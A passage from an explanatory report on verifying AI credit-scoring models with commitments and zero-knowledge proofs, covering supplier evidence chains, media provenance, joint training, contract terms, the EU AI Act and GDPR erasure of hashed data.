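| The same files on a new server | Same commitment | The enclave's attestation, if there is one |
| A new commitment to the same weights | A proof that both commitments fix the same weights | Nothing else |
| A new cut-off | Same weights, new rule | Error rate and approval gap |
| A correction to the code that prepares the data | Same weights, new code | Error rate and approval gap |
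| The same weights stored with fewer bits | Made from the old weights by a stated method | Error rate and approval gap, with a check of the conversion |
| Training on new records | New weights and new data | Everything, including any proof of training |

The second row applies to FlashProve, for example, because a provider has to make a new commitment after about 16 million requests.

Repeating the test of the error rate is expensive because the lender needs new repayment records. For a small change, it can compare the two versions instead. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was also wrong or where the two disagree, so

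error of new version ≤ error of old version + share of decisions that differ

The lender can measure the last term on recent applications without knowing who repaid. Suppose it draws 10,000 applications after the vendor seals the new version, and the vendor proves that the two versions disagree on 40 of them, or 0.4%. If the true share were 0.7% or more, the chance of seeing so few disagreements would be less than 0.0001, by an exact binomial calculation. The lender can therefore use 0.7% as an upper limit. If the audit showed that the old version's error was at most 15%, the new version's is then at most 15.7% for the same kind of applicants.

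By the same reasoning, the approval gap between two groups can grow by at most the sum of the shares of decisions that changed in each group. The lender has to measure the groups separately, because all 40 changed decisions might be in one small group. These allowances add up, so after ten such updates the limit on the error rate would have risen from 15% to 22%. The lender should therefore insist on a full test once the total allowance passes an agreed figure.

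Sometimes the vendor has to act quickly, for instance when a new version refuses everyone with a hyphenated surname. The firms can agree in advance that the vendor may return to the last audited version at any time, as long as it registers the switch, but may not move to an untested one. The vendor must therefore keep old versions working. It will need them anyway if a borrower who was refused in 2026 asks for a proof in 2031.

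## Linking evidence along a chain of suppliers

The hypothetical lender can now check how often the vendor's model is wrong and whether its own scores come from that model, but it knows nothing about the records behind the model. The supplier could sign a commitment to its records, and the vendor could prove that it trained the model on a committed file. The two help the lender only if they refer to the same file. In general, the output of one organisation's proof must exactly match the input to the next.

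Balan and colleagues divide the work into six stages:

| Stage | What has to be shown | Who shows it in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The records are authentic | Supplier |
| Extraction and analysis | The training set came from the raw data by stated steps | Vendor |
| Training | The weights came from training on that set | Vendor |
| Evaluation | The model passes the agreed test | Vendor, on the lender's audit set |
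| Inference | A score came from that model | Vendor |
| Unlearning | A withdrawn record no longer influences the model | Vendor, for the supplier |

In 2025 they knew of no system that connected all the stages, because researchers had mostly worked on one stage at a time. They also advise against a single proof of everything. Engineers would have to redesign it for each new kind of model or data, the vendor would have to prove the training again for every score, and a proof system that is fast for training may be slow for inference.

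### Passing a commitment from one step to the next

Balan and colleagues propose linking separate proofs through shared commitments. Whoever carries out a step does the following:

1. Take the previous step's output, with its commitment.
2. Check that the two match.
3. Do the work of this step.
4. Commit to the result.
5. Prove that steps 2 to 4 were correct.

In the invented example, let D be the supplier's records, T the cleaned training set and M the model. The chain then looks like this:

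| Evidence | Starts from | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's signature on its records | | com_D |
| Vendor's proof that T = Clean(D) | com_D | com_T |
| Vendor's proof that M = Train(T) | com_T | com_M |
| Vendor's proof that M passes the test | com_M | "pass" |
| Vendor's proof that M gives score y for applicant x | com_M | y |

The lender checks the supplier's signature and each proof, then compares the commitments. If the vendor cleaned one file and trained on another, the com_T at the end of the second row would differ from the one at the start of the third. The lender never sees D, T or M. The vendor makes the cleaning and training proofs once, and repeats only the last row for each new score.

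The chain works best with reusable proofs. The training proof by Melissaris and colleagues is not reusable, so the vendor would have to repeat it for the lender, using the same two commitments.

A link can also break even if the model stays the same. In the credit-risk example of Scaramuzza and colleagues, the commitment covers the compiled circuit, its rounding settings and its lookup tables as well as the weights. Recompiling the circuit changes the commitment and invalidates all earlier proofs. A vendor that upgrades its proof software must therefore either prove that the old and new commitments contain the same weights or restart the chain from the training step.

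### The gap between raw records and training data

Balan and colleagues found the biggest gap in data preparation, where a trainer selects records and converts them into the numbers that the training program reads. They cite proofs for a few separate operations, such as filtering, sorting and joining tables, but proofs that connect these operations to training are rare.

A proof that the vendor selected its training records correctly must also cover the records it dropped. Suppose the supplier delivers 1,048,576 records. The vendor drops 41,000 that the supplier has withdrawn and 12,576 that have no repayment outcome, which leaves 995,000. If the vendor proves only that every training record is in the supplier's file, it could drop another 20,000 borrowers who defaulted, and the proof would still verify.

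The circuit therefore marks each of the 1,048,576 records 1 for "keep" or 0 for "drop", and checks that the mark follows from the agreed rules. It then has to show that the training set contains exactly the records marked 1, in any order. One way is to pick a random number z after the vendor has committed to both lists, subtract each record from z, and check that the results multiply to the same product for both lists. If the kept records are 5 and 9, the training set is 9 and 5, and z is 20, both products are 15 × 11 = 165. If the vendor had replaced the 9 with an 8, the second product would be 15 × 12 = 180.

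Conversion needs a proof too, and the vendor has to convert live applications in the same way as the training records. If it replaced missing incomes with 28,000 in training but uses 35,000 for new applicants, the model will score applicants with missing incomes on a different basis from the one it learned. The training and inference proofs should therefore refer to the same committed conversion program.

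*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) handles part of this with a manifest that ties the data sources, hashes of the preparation code and the rules for eligible data to the dataset commitment. The manifest commits the trainer to a claim about which code it used. But a hash of the code is not evidence that the trainer ran it, so the cleaning step still needs its own proof.

Some cleaning is expensive to prove. If an AI model removes unsuitable images, the trainer needs a proof of inference for every image. Kang and colleagues calculated a price of about 17 cents per example in 2022, so proofs for a million images would cost about $170,000. Other cleaning follows no rule, as when an employee deletes a record that looks odd. The vendor can list such deletions separately, and the lender can limit how many it accepts.

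The invented firms can avoid most of this work, because the supplier already has the records. The vendor can send the supplier the cleaning program and the salts for the training set. The supplier runs the program, recomputes com_T and signs it. The lender then has to trust the supplier's signature, but it already relies on the supplier for the records. With several suppliers, each can do this only for its own part of the training set.

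The last of the six stages applies when the supplier withdraws a record after training. Retraining without the record removes its influence completely. Faster, approximate methods adjust the existing weights and may leave some of that influence behind. Balan and colleagues describe a system that proves the removal and the record's absence from the new training set, but the person who asked for the removal has to check every later version in case the record returns. Anyone who has both the old and new models may also be able to work out what the trainer deleted. For a small credit model, retraining and producing a new proof takes less than an hour, so the vendor has little reason to use an approximate method.

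### When the two firms' systems do not fit

Suppose the supplier built its Merkle tree with SHA-256, and the vendor's proof system uses Poseidon. The two roots look unrelated even if the records are identical. A bridging proof would have to show:

"I know records D and salts such that the SHA-256 root and the Poseidon root both fix D."

This is a lot of work for a large file. With records of up to 86 bytes, each leaf and each parent in the tree fills two 64-byte blocks, so the tree has about 4.2 million blocks. At 27,000 constraints per block, the SHA-256 half of the proof needs about 113 billion constraints, compared with about 1 billion for the Poseidon half. The supplier does much less work if it computes both roots before delivery and signs them together. The vendor receives the file, so it can recompute both roots.

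If the supplier writes a balance as 250.50 and the vendor stores it as 25050 cents, the bridging proof has to include the conversion. Both firms also have to give the field the same meaning. Suppose the supplier records a 3 to mean three days late, and the vendor reads it as three missed payments. A proof that the two files match will still verify, even though three days late is harmless and three missed payments may count as a default.

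Proof systems can also store the same number differently. If the training proof rounds weights to multiples of 1/4,096 and the inference proof uses multiples of 1/1,024, a weight of 0.05 becomes 205 in the first and 51 in the second. The bridging proof must show that 51 is 205 divided by 4 and rounded. Negative numbers also differ, because each system wraps around at its own prime. With the primes 23 and 29, −4 is stored as 19 in one system and 25 in the other. The proof must also show that both represent the same number within an agreed range.

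According to Balan and colleagues, proofs of training and proofs of inference often have incompatible designs. ZkAudit produces both kinds of proof in a single system, so they link directly. A separate proof could also bridge incompatible designs, but Balan and colleagues were not sure that it would be efficient.

Bridging is easy when both commitments are Pedersen commitments with the same g and h. *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) describes the kind of proof needed. In the earlier example, with arithmetic modulo 23, g = 2 and h = 8, the number 5 has the commitment 18 with salt 4 and the commitment 12 with salt 9. Dividing 18 by 12 gives 13, because 12 × 13 = 156, which wraps around to 18. Both commitments contain the same power of g, so it cancels out and leaves only a power of h. The exponent of h is 4 − 9 = −5, which becomes 6 because exponents wrap around at 11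 here, and 8^6 is 13.

The vendor can prove that it knows this exponent without revealing it:

1. It picks a random number, say 3, and sends 8^3 = 6.
2. The lender picks a random challenge, say 2.
3. The vendor sends 3 + 2 × 6 = 15, which wraps around to 4.
4. The lender checks that 8^4 equals 6 × 13^2. Both are 2.

If the commitments contained different numbers, a power of g would remain after the division. The vendor could then answer the challenges reliably only if it knew how g and h were related.

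### Establishing that the records are real

Every proof in the chain will verify even if the supplier invented its borrowers. To rule this out, the lender needs evidence from somebody who knows whether the borrowers repaid, such as the banks that made the loans. If a bank signs each record before the supplier receives it, the supplier can prove in zero knowledge that its committed records carry the bank's signatures.

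Such proofs are now fast. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving possession of one ordinary ECDSA signature takes 16.7 milliseconds on a recent Mac, and proving possession of three takes 38.3 milliseconds. Each additional signature adds about 11 milliseconds, so a million would take about three hours at that rate. A bank could reduce this to one signature a month by signing the root of a Merkle tree over that month's records. If it also signs the number of loans, the supplier cannot leave some out unnoticed. Proving possession of one signature designed to resist quantum computers takes 858 milliseconds.

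*ZKPROV* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. An authority signs a description of a dataset, and the provider proves that the signature is valid and that its answers come from a model tied to that dataset. The tie is a number calculated from the changes in the model's weights and the signed description. But one can calculate such a number for any set of weights, so the tie does not by itself prove that the provider trained on the data.

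Many sources do not sign their records. Allen and colleagues describe a bank whose loan applicants download financial documents from other websites and could alter the figures before uploading them. They suggest using an oracle, a program that relays data from a website with evidence that the data came from that site. The applicant logs in and starts the connection, so the website doesn't have to change anything. The invented lender's applicants could use an oracle to confirm their income. It is less suitable for the supplier, which would need a million borrowers to log in.

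An oracle or a signature establishes where a record came from but not whether it is true.

### C2PA and permitted edits

A model that checks photographs of payslips or identity cards needs authentic images. The C2PA standard attaches a signed list of statements, called a manifest, to a media file. The statements can cover who made the file, the device they used, and any edits. A manifest can refer to the manifests of the source files, which makes a chain much like the one from com_D to com_M. The owner can add a statement about whether others may use the file for AI training.

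Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA in 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The standard is voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the manifest, so a missing manifest is not evidence about a photograph. Even when a manifest is valid, its signature cannot reveal unrecorded edits or show that a scene is true, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) mentions attackers who replace a manifest with one that contains different statements.

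The signing device is another weak point. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that software on an ordinary device will sign a fake video stream if an attacker feeds it one. Microsoft helped to found C2PA, and its report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that cameras need secure enclaves before their offline signatures can give high confidence. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, a signing certificate can indicate how secure the device is.

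Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, are harsher. They analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 and found that the standard did not achieve its own security goals. Among their examples:

- A photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid.
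- They changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The signature does not protect that part of the file, and a checking tool displayed the false location.
- They replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the tools showed the new date without a warning.
- An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file was the same.

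The standard leaves locations unprotected so that people can remove them for privacy, and it makes checks for revoked certificates optional for the same reason. Version 2.3 adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. A buyer of training images should check for revoked certificates itself, record the file's hash in an independent log on arrival, and treat the location as unverified.

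Editing causes a further problem, because even a harmless crop invalidates the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then the buyer has to trust that software. With a zero-knowledge proof, the seller can instead show:

"I know a photograph with a valid camera signature, and cropping it in the stated way gives this image."

Balan and colleagues trace how quickly these proofs improved. An early system, PhotoProof, needed 306 seconds for an image of 128 by 128 pixels. A later one, ZK-IMG, was about 100 times faster, and another took under a second to prove that part of an ultra-high-definition image had been blacked out. VerITAS combines such proofs with C2PA. The supplier could use the same method to prove that a borrower's record is the one the bank signed, with only the name removed.

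These proofs show that an edit is on the permitted list but not that it is fair. A permitted crop may still cut out the detail that matters, such as the word "specimen" on an identity card.

### Training together without pooling the data

Suppose three banks want to train a credit model together but will not show one another their records. They can split their records among several computers and train the model by joint computation.

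When a refused applicant later asks whose records led to the refusal, the banks have to enter their records again for the audit, and a bank with bad data could enter a tidied version. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Arc that prevents this. Each bank commits to its records before training, and the computers check its input against the commitment during training and again at the audit.

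Recomputing an ordinary hash inside a joint computation is slow. Arc treats the records as a polynomial instead. If a bank's records are 3, 1 and 2, the polynomial is 3X + X² + 2X³, and the check works like this:

1. The bank, which has already committed to the polynomial, also commits to a random number, say 10. It enters this number and its records into the joint computation.
2. The computers pick a random value for X, say 2.
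3. They calculate 10 + 6 + 4 + 16 = 36 from the parts they hold, and reveal only this total. The random 10 hides what the rest adds up to.
4. The bank proves that its committed polynomial and random number also give 36 when X is 2.

If the bank had entered 3, 1 and 4, the total would have been 52. In practice the computers choose X from more than 2^250 values, so two different files almost never give the same total. The third step is fast because each computer only adds its parts and multiplies them by public numbers, which it can do without sending messages.

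Lycklama and colleagues compared Arc with checks that use ordinary commitments:

| Model | Joint training | Added by Arc | Added with SHA-3 | Added with Pedersen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction, 3,000 weights | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Image network, 3.9 million weights | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| Language model, 85 million weights | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

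These times are for three computers that follow the protocol and share a fast local network, and some of the longer times are extrapolated. The check adds relatively more time when the model is in use, taking at least ten times as long as the prediction, though still only seconds to a few minutes. Converting numbers from the system used for training to the one used for commitments takes 35% to 66% of that time.

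After training, the parties get a signed receipt that lists the commitments to every bank's data and to the model. This receipt adds 496 bytes of storage, and the receipt for a single prediction adds 720 bytes, however large the model is. If a bank's records do not match its commitment at the audit, the computers can identify that bank. Arc cannot detect records that were false from the start.

In federated learning, a better-known way to train a model together, each bank trains on its own computers and shares only the changes to the model's weights. Balan and colleagues suggest that participants commit to their data and prove that the changes came from it, and they cite a working example for linear regression. Allen and colleagues are sceptical of federated learning because it doesn't check what participants contribute, requires a lot of communication, and produces less accurate models than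 training in one place. They prefer to pool the data in a secure enclave, which can also attest who contributed data and how the training ran.

By 2026, at least one field, medicine, had not put either proposal into practice. Allen and colleagues report that medical organisations pool their data in ordinary cloud services with access controls and data-use agreements, and trust the cloud company.

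### Standards for proofs

Two firms that use the same standard need fewer bridging proofs. In 2025 Balan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs, and no general format for exchanging them outside particular systems such as blockchains. The ZKProof initiative supports standardisation, but the methods change so fast that a standard can soon be out of date.

Since then the Crypto Forum, a research group that works alongside the IETF, has made progress on the basic parts. Its third numbered draft, dated 17 August 2026, includes the proofs about Pedersen commitments that Orrù and Yun describe. It defines how to write down a statement and its proof, and gives test examples for two mathematical groups. A companion draft from March 2026, listed in *Crypto Forum (cfrg) Internet Drafts*, covers the Fiat-Shamir method, the hashing step that makes a proof reusable.

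*Longfellow ZK* (Frigo and shelat, 2026) proposes a proof system for circuits in general, whose security depends only on SHA-256. A second organisation has written a compatible implementation, and a European specification for age checks lists the system as a planned experimental feature. Personal credentials are a much simpler use than credit models, because their circuits are small and many people need the same ones.

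Pedersen commitments make bridging easy, but a large quantum computer would break their binding. Frigo and colleagues consider it "not responsible" in 2026 to deploy new cryptography based on elliptic curves, the usual setting for Pedersen commitments. But Scaramuzza and colleagues accept a system with the same weakness for their credit-risk example because they expect the evidence to matter for only 5 to 10 years, an assumption that would not hold for a 25-year mortgage.

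All three documents are still drafts and can change. Orrù and Yun leave out how to combine proofs from different systems, which is the main problem for a chain of suppliers. Frigo and colleagues plan a separate document for circuits but have not found a group to publish it. None of the drafts covers how to round a model's weights or describe a cleaning step, and SCITT also leaves these matters to the partners.

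### What to agree before sealing anything

Without a common standard, the partners have to write their own specification. It should settle at least the following:

1. **The chain.** Which steps need evidence, who provides it, and which commitment connects each step to the next.
2. **The records.** One canonical form, with the unit and meaning of every field, including exactly what counts as a default.
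3. **The commitments.** The hash functions, the layout of the Merkle tree and the use of salts. If two proof systems need different commitments, whoever creates the file computes both.
4. **The cleaning program.** The rules for dropping records, filling in missing values and recording deletions by hand.
5. **The numbers.** The scale factor, the rounding rule and the range of values allowed.
6. **The proof software.** The exact version, whether its proofs are reusable, and what happens to old proofs after an upgrade.
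7. **The sources.** Which banks or devices sign their records, where to find their public keys, and how to learn that a key is no longer valid.

The invented firms should then test the whole chain on 100 made-up records. The supplier seals the records, the vendor cleans them and trains a small model, and the lender checks every link. Next, the vendor changes one balance by a cent after the supplier has sealed the file, and the firms run the chain again. If the lender's checks still pass, one of the links is missing, and the firms can fix it before they seal a million real records.

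## Contracts, data protection and record-keeping

Once the hypothetical firms have tested their chain of evidence, the lender can check any proof the vendor sends. But the vendor may not send one, blaming a software upgrade or saying that the request endangers a trade secret, and cryptography cannot make it respond. The lender therefore needs a contract that penalises the vendor for a missing proof and complies with the laws on AI and personal data.

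### What the contract should settle

The lender's auditor and financial regulator may also need proofs, so the contract should name them even though they do not sign it. The lender has no contract with the data supplier, which is beyond its accountability horizon, so it cannot demand anything from the supplier. The vendor therefore has to obtain matching promises from the supplier.

A late proof should count as a failed one. Otherwise, a vendor that expected a proof to fail would do better to send nothing. Some failures are innocent, so the vendor should have a short time to fix the problem. A first failure should lead to more checks before termination.

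To deter cheating, the penalty has to exceed G/p, where G is what the vendor gains by cheating and p is the probability that the checks detect it. Suppose the vendor earns $10,000 by raising ten scores in a month with 20,000 applications. With 300 random checks, the chance of finding at least one of the raised scores is about 14%, so the penalty has to exceed $71,000. With 2,000 checks, the chance is about 65%, and a penalty of $15,400 is enough. The extra 1,700 proofs would cost $289 at 17 cents each. Adding checks is probably better than setting the higher penalty, since courts in some countries refuse to enforce penalties far out of proportion to what is at stake.

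The firms also have to divide the cost of the proofs. If the lender pays nothing, it could send the vendor too many requests, but if it pays for every proof, it might stop checking. The vendor can include an agreed number of proofs in its price and charge for any beyond that.

If the vendor closes, the lender will depend on whoever holds the opening. The custodians of the split salt need exact conditions for releasing their parts, such as the vendor's insolvency. An auditor should recompute com from the deposited files when they arrive. Otherwise, the lender may learn only after the vendor goes bankrupt that it has been paying to store the wrong version.

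### Model terms for the lender and vendor

The following invented terms are a starting point, which a lawyer would have to adapt to local law.

1. **Model.** The Vendor shall compute every score with the model that the commitment in Schedule 1 fixes. It shall register a new commitment, and obtain the Lender's signature, before using another model.
2. **Proofs.** The Lender, its auditor or its financial regulator may demand a proof of any score. The Vendor shall deliver it within five working days.
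3. **Openings.** If a proof fails and the Vendor does not correct it under clause 4, the auditor named in Schedule 2 may demand an opening of the model. The Vendor shall provide it within ten working days. The auditor shall report its findings to the Lender but shall not pass on the weights.
4. **Failure.** A late proof counts as a failed proof. The Vendor has ten working days to correct a failure. If it does not, it shall refund that month's fees and return to the last audited model. After two uncorrected failures in a year, the Lender may end the contract.
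5. **Cost.** The monthly fee covers 2,000 random checks and 40 disputed scores. The Lender shall pay the cost of any further proofs, except those that fail.
6. **Deposit.** The Vendor shall deposit the opening of each version before using it. The custodians shall release it to the auditor if the Vendor becomes insolvent, stops supporting the model or misses the deadline in clause 3.
7. **Data.** The Vendor promises that its training records are genuine and lawfully obtained, and shall obtain the same promise from its supplier. A valid proof does not cancel these promises.
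8. **Deletion.** When the law requires the Vendor to erase a person's record, it shall also destroy the salt and tell the Lender which proofs it can no longer make.

Clause 7 is there because the proofs cannot show that the records are genuine.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, the firms cannot settle everything by contract. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2027 date applies to credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)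 notes.

The Act would call the invented vendor a provider and the lender a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from a law firm, gives the wording of the duties between firms:

| Who informs whom | What they must provide | Article |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier of a model, tool, service, component or process informs the provider | The information, technical access and help set out in a written agreement | 25(4) |
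| The original provider informs a firm that takes over as provider | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing | 25(2) |
| The deployer informs the provider or distributor, and the regulator | Risks it discovers and serious incidents | 26(5) |
| The deployer of a credit model informs the regulator | The results of an assessment of the model's impact on fundamental rights | 27 |

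The second row would apply if the lender sold the model under its own name or modified it substantially, because the lender would then become the provider. An original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor of credit models can hardly specify that, since its system is high-risk from the start.

Article 25(4) does not mention datasets, so it may not cover the data supplier. The European Union added breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) to the offences in Article 99(4), which carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the new entry applies to "providers and operators", and a firm that only sells data does not clearly fit the Act's definition of either. The vendor's contract with the supplier is therefore the safer basis for demanding commitments. The AI Office, the part of the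 European Commission that supervises some AI systems, may publish free, voluntary model terms for agreements under Article 25(4).

Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market before the start date has to meet these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor could use a commitment dated before December 2027 to show that it still sells the same model. This exemption gives the lender another reason to put the duties in the contract.

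### Can a proof replace documents?

A cryptographic commitment cannot replace disclosure to a regulator. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation from which authorities can assess whether the system complies. The amendment lets smaller firms use a simplified form, but they still have to supply the information. Article 74(12), which the amendment left unchanged, gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. Under Article 74(13), authorities can also see source code, but only if they need it to assess the system and have found tests based on the data and documentation insufficient.

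A vendor that offered only a proof of its error rate would leave most of this unanswered, including how the supplier collected the records and who can overrule a score. But commitments can make the regulator's inspection more reliable. If the vendor hands over its training data, the regulator can compute the commitment and compare it with the one in the proof of training. The two would not match if the vendor had prepared a cleaner dataset for the inspection.

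Firms have more room to use proofs with each other. Under Article 25(4), a supplier and a provider specify the necessary information in a written agreement, so they could agree on a proof in place of some documents, provided the provider can still meet its own duties. Article 25(2) is stricter because it expressly requires documentation.

Article 78 of the Act also requires authorities to keep firms' trade secrets and source code confidential, subject to exceptions in trade-secrets law. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. However, vendors may not expect that, under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain their documents from the market surveillance authority when their work requires it.

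Article 25(5) protects trade secrets when firms share information under Article 25(2), but it does not mention the written agreements under Article 25(4), so those agreements need their own confidentiality clause.

### When a commitment is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. A commitment to a model's weights will not usually count as such information, but a commitment to one borrower's record may, even though it looks like random characters.

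The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed hashed personal data on 7 July 2026 in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines state that a salted hash of personal data is itself personal data, because whoever holds the record and the salt can still connect the hash to a person. They also warn that a hash without a salt or secret key generally gives too little protection on a public blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers copy.

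A salted hash may be personal data for the supplier but not for a lender that receives it without the salt. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that data stripped of direct identifiers are not personal data for every recipient in every case. The guidelines do not discuss Merkle roots. A root over a million salted records reveals much less about any one borrower than a list of leaves would, so the supplier should publish only the root and keep the leaves private.

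Permanent ledgers are a particular problem because the supplier cannot remove an entry. The EDPB says that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the law, and that a ledger's permanence does not justify keeping personal data for as long as the ledger exists. It prefers ledgers with controlled access and advises firms to consider other tools if they don't need a blockchain. A transparency log raises the same difficulty, even if it is not a blockchain, because it is also append-only.

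If a firm must put something on a ledger, the guidelines recommend a commitment, a keyed hash or a pointer, with the data stored elsewhere. A later passage advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain at all. That warning does not mention commitments, but it makes the advice on hashes somewhat inconsistent.

### Does destroying the salt count as erasure?

Deleting the salt can prevent anyone from linking a hash to the original data, if the firm destroys the record too. The EDPB says deletion should have this effect provided the salt was long, random and never leaked and the hash function remains secure. It is more definite about "perfectly hiding" commitments, saying that once the data and the salt are gone, nobody can recover the data or even recognise them from the commitment.

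Pedersen commitments are slightly better for data protection because they are perfectly hiding, unlike salted SHA-256 hashes. Salted hashes are still better for evidence that has to stay binding for decades. For the invented firms, the simplest option is to use salted hashes and keep the individual leaves off any permanent ledger.

Suppose a borrower validly asks the supplier to erase their record. The firms would have to do the following:

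1. The supplier deletes the record and its salt, including backups.
2. The vendor deletes its own copies and any cleaned version of the record.
3. The custodians delete any part of the salt that they hold.
4. An auditor who once received an opening of the record deletes that too, unless the law requires the auditor to keep it.
5. The supplier keeps the bare leaf hash, because it needs it to open neighbouring records.

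Even after deletion, anyone who still has both the record and the salt can link the hash on the ledger to the borrower. The supplier therefore needs a list of everyone who has received this pair, known as an opening. A log entry should not contain a borrower's name or account number, because a descriptive label can also identify the borrower after the record is deleted.

Correcting data on a ledger is easier than erasing them. The EDPB accepts that a firm can sometimes correct an entry by adding another that cancels it, but if the law requires the incorrect data to be removed, the firm has to erase them as it would any other record.

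### Keeping evidence while deleting data

An auditor wants the vendor to keep every opening in case a new question comes up, but data protection law requires the vendor to delete personal data it no longer needs for the stated purpose. The GDPR allows a firm to refuse erasure where it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, but the mere possibility that a future auditor might want the records is unlikely to qualify.

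The conflict is smaller for models than for datasets. To prove an old credit score, the vendor needs the weights and the applicant's details but not the training records. The lender can store the applicant's details and send them back when it wants a proof, so the vendor doesn't need to keep its own copy. But the vendor needs every committed training record to make a new proof of training, so it can't make one after deleting any of them.

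It should therefore make the agreed proofs before it deletes anything. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the borrowers, so the vendor can keep it much longer than the records. The proof has to be reusable, so that a regulator can still check it later. Nor can the vendor answer a question that nobody asked before the deletion. A retention plan for the invented firms might look like this:

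| Evidence | Who keeps it | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments, receipts and finished proofs | Both firms | The loans have ended and the time for legal claims has passed |
| Weights, code and their salts | Vendor, with a deposit | The same date |
| Vendor's copy of the borrowers' records, with salts | Vendor | It has finished the training and the agreed proofs, or must erase a record earlier |
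| Applicants' details and scores | Lender | The retention period under financial rules ends |
| Ethnicity labels for a fairness test | Lender | It has corrected any bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first |

Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law, such as the GDPR, provides otherwise. Regulated financial firms keep these logs with their other financial records. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. The AI Office can also order firms it supervises to retain data and documents. Such an order is unlikely to apply to the hypothetical vendor, because the Office mainly supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model and systems within very large online platforms.

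The last row of the table comes from the new Article 4a, which lets firms use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias when other data is not enough. They must delete the data afterwards and may not pass it to other parties. That rules out an ordinary fairness proof, in which the vendor sees the whole audit set. Instead, the lender can send the applications without the ethnicity labels, have the vendor prove each decision, and calculate the approval gap itself.

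### How people respond to record-keeping

Record-keeping duties also affect the people who keep the records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals from 21 countries who had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The paper uses "accountability capture" to describe how organisations rearrange their work to produce the required records, with side effects that may be unintended.

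Of the 100 respondents, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customer details. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the records. One reported that people had made mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit.

The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, and most had no more than five years' experience. The survey therefore shows that evasion happens but not how common it is.

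Commitments would make it easier to detect whether a firm altered its records after learning of an audit. If the firm registered a commitment to its records every night, an auditor could ask it to open one made before the audit was announced. But employees who know about the nightly commitments may enter flattering figures from the start, or settle awkward matters by telephone to keep them out of the records.

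How managers use the records probably affects their accuracy, because an employee whose bonus depends on a record has a reason to distort it. In the survey, 47 respondents said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". Chappidi and colleagues suggest restricting the use of such records for worker surveillance. The invented vendor could also let staff register corrections without punishment, so that they have less reason to hide honest mistakes.

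Firms may also collect too much data. Chappidi and colleagues warn that organisations may record everything at first and decide later what they need, contrary to the data protection principle of collecting only what is necessary. Sixteen respondents said their organisations had to record information they would rather not have. Cryptographic commitments could make this worse, because a firm can commit to a million records as easily as a thousand. The hash takes up almost no space, but the firm still has to store and protect the data behind it.

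### Two views of selective proof

Supporters see selective proof as a way to get information that firms would otherwise keep secret. Their main argument is Bamberger and colleagues' "verification dilemma". For the invented lender, the realistic alternative to a proof is a sales brochure. Shen and colleagues add that outsiders can rarely establish whether a developer has reported all its training data, because they don't know which missing items to test for. A proof of training on a committed dataset can establish this for the training it covers, without revealing the data. Shen and colleagues name stronger disclosure duties and less revealing methods of verification as the two ways to close the gap between what transparency laws promise and what they require.

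Critics reply that the firm still chooses which questions to answer. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, who argues that "transparency-washing" can serve large technology companies by giving the illusion of real change. They also cite a study by Archon Fung and colleagues of 18 disclosure policies, which found that the policies often failed because firms exploited loopholes or gave poor information. Neither work is about zero-knowledge proofs, but such a proof could make the problem worse because people may take its mathematical certainty as a judgement on the whole model.

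Suppose there are ten fairness measures and a poor model has a 30% chance of passing each one. If the results were independent, the model's chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a vendor free to choose the measure could still usually produce a valid proof that the model passed.

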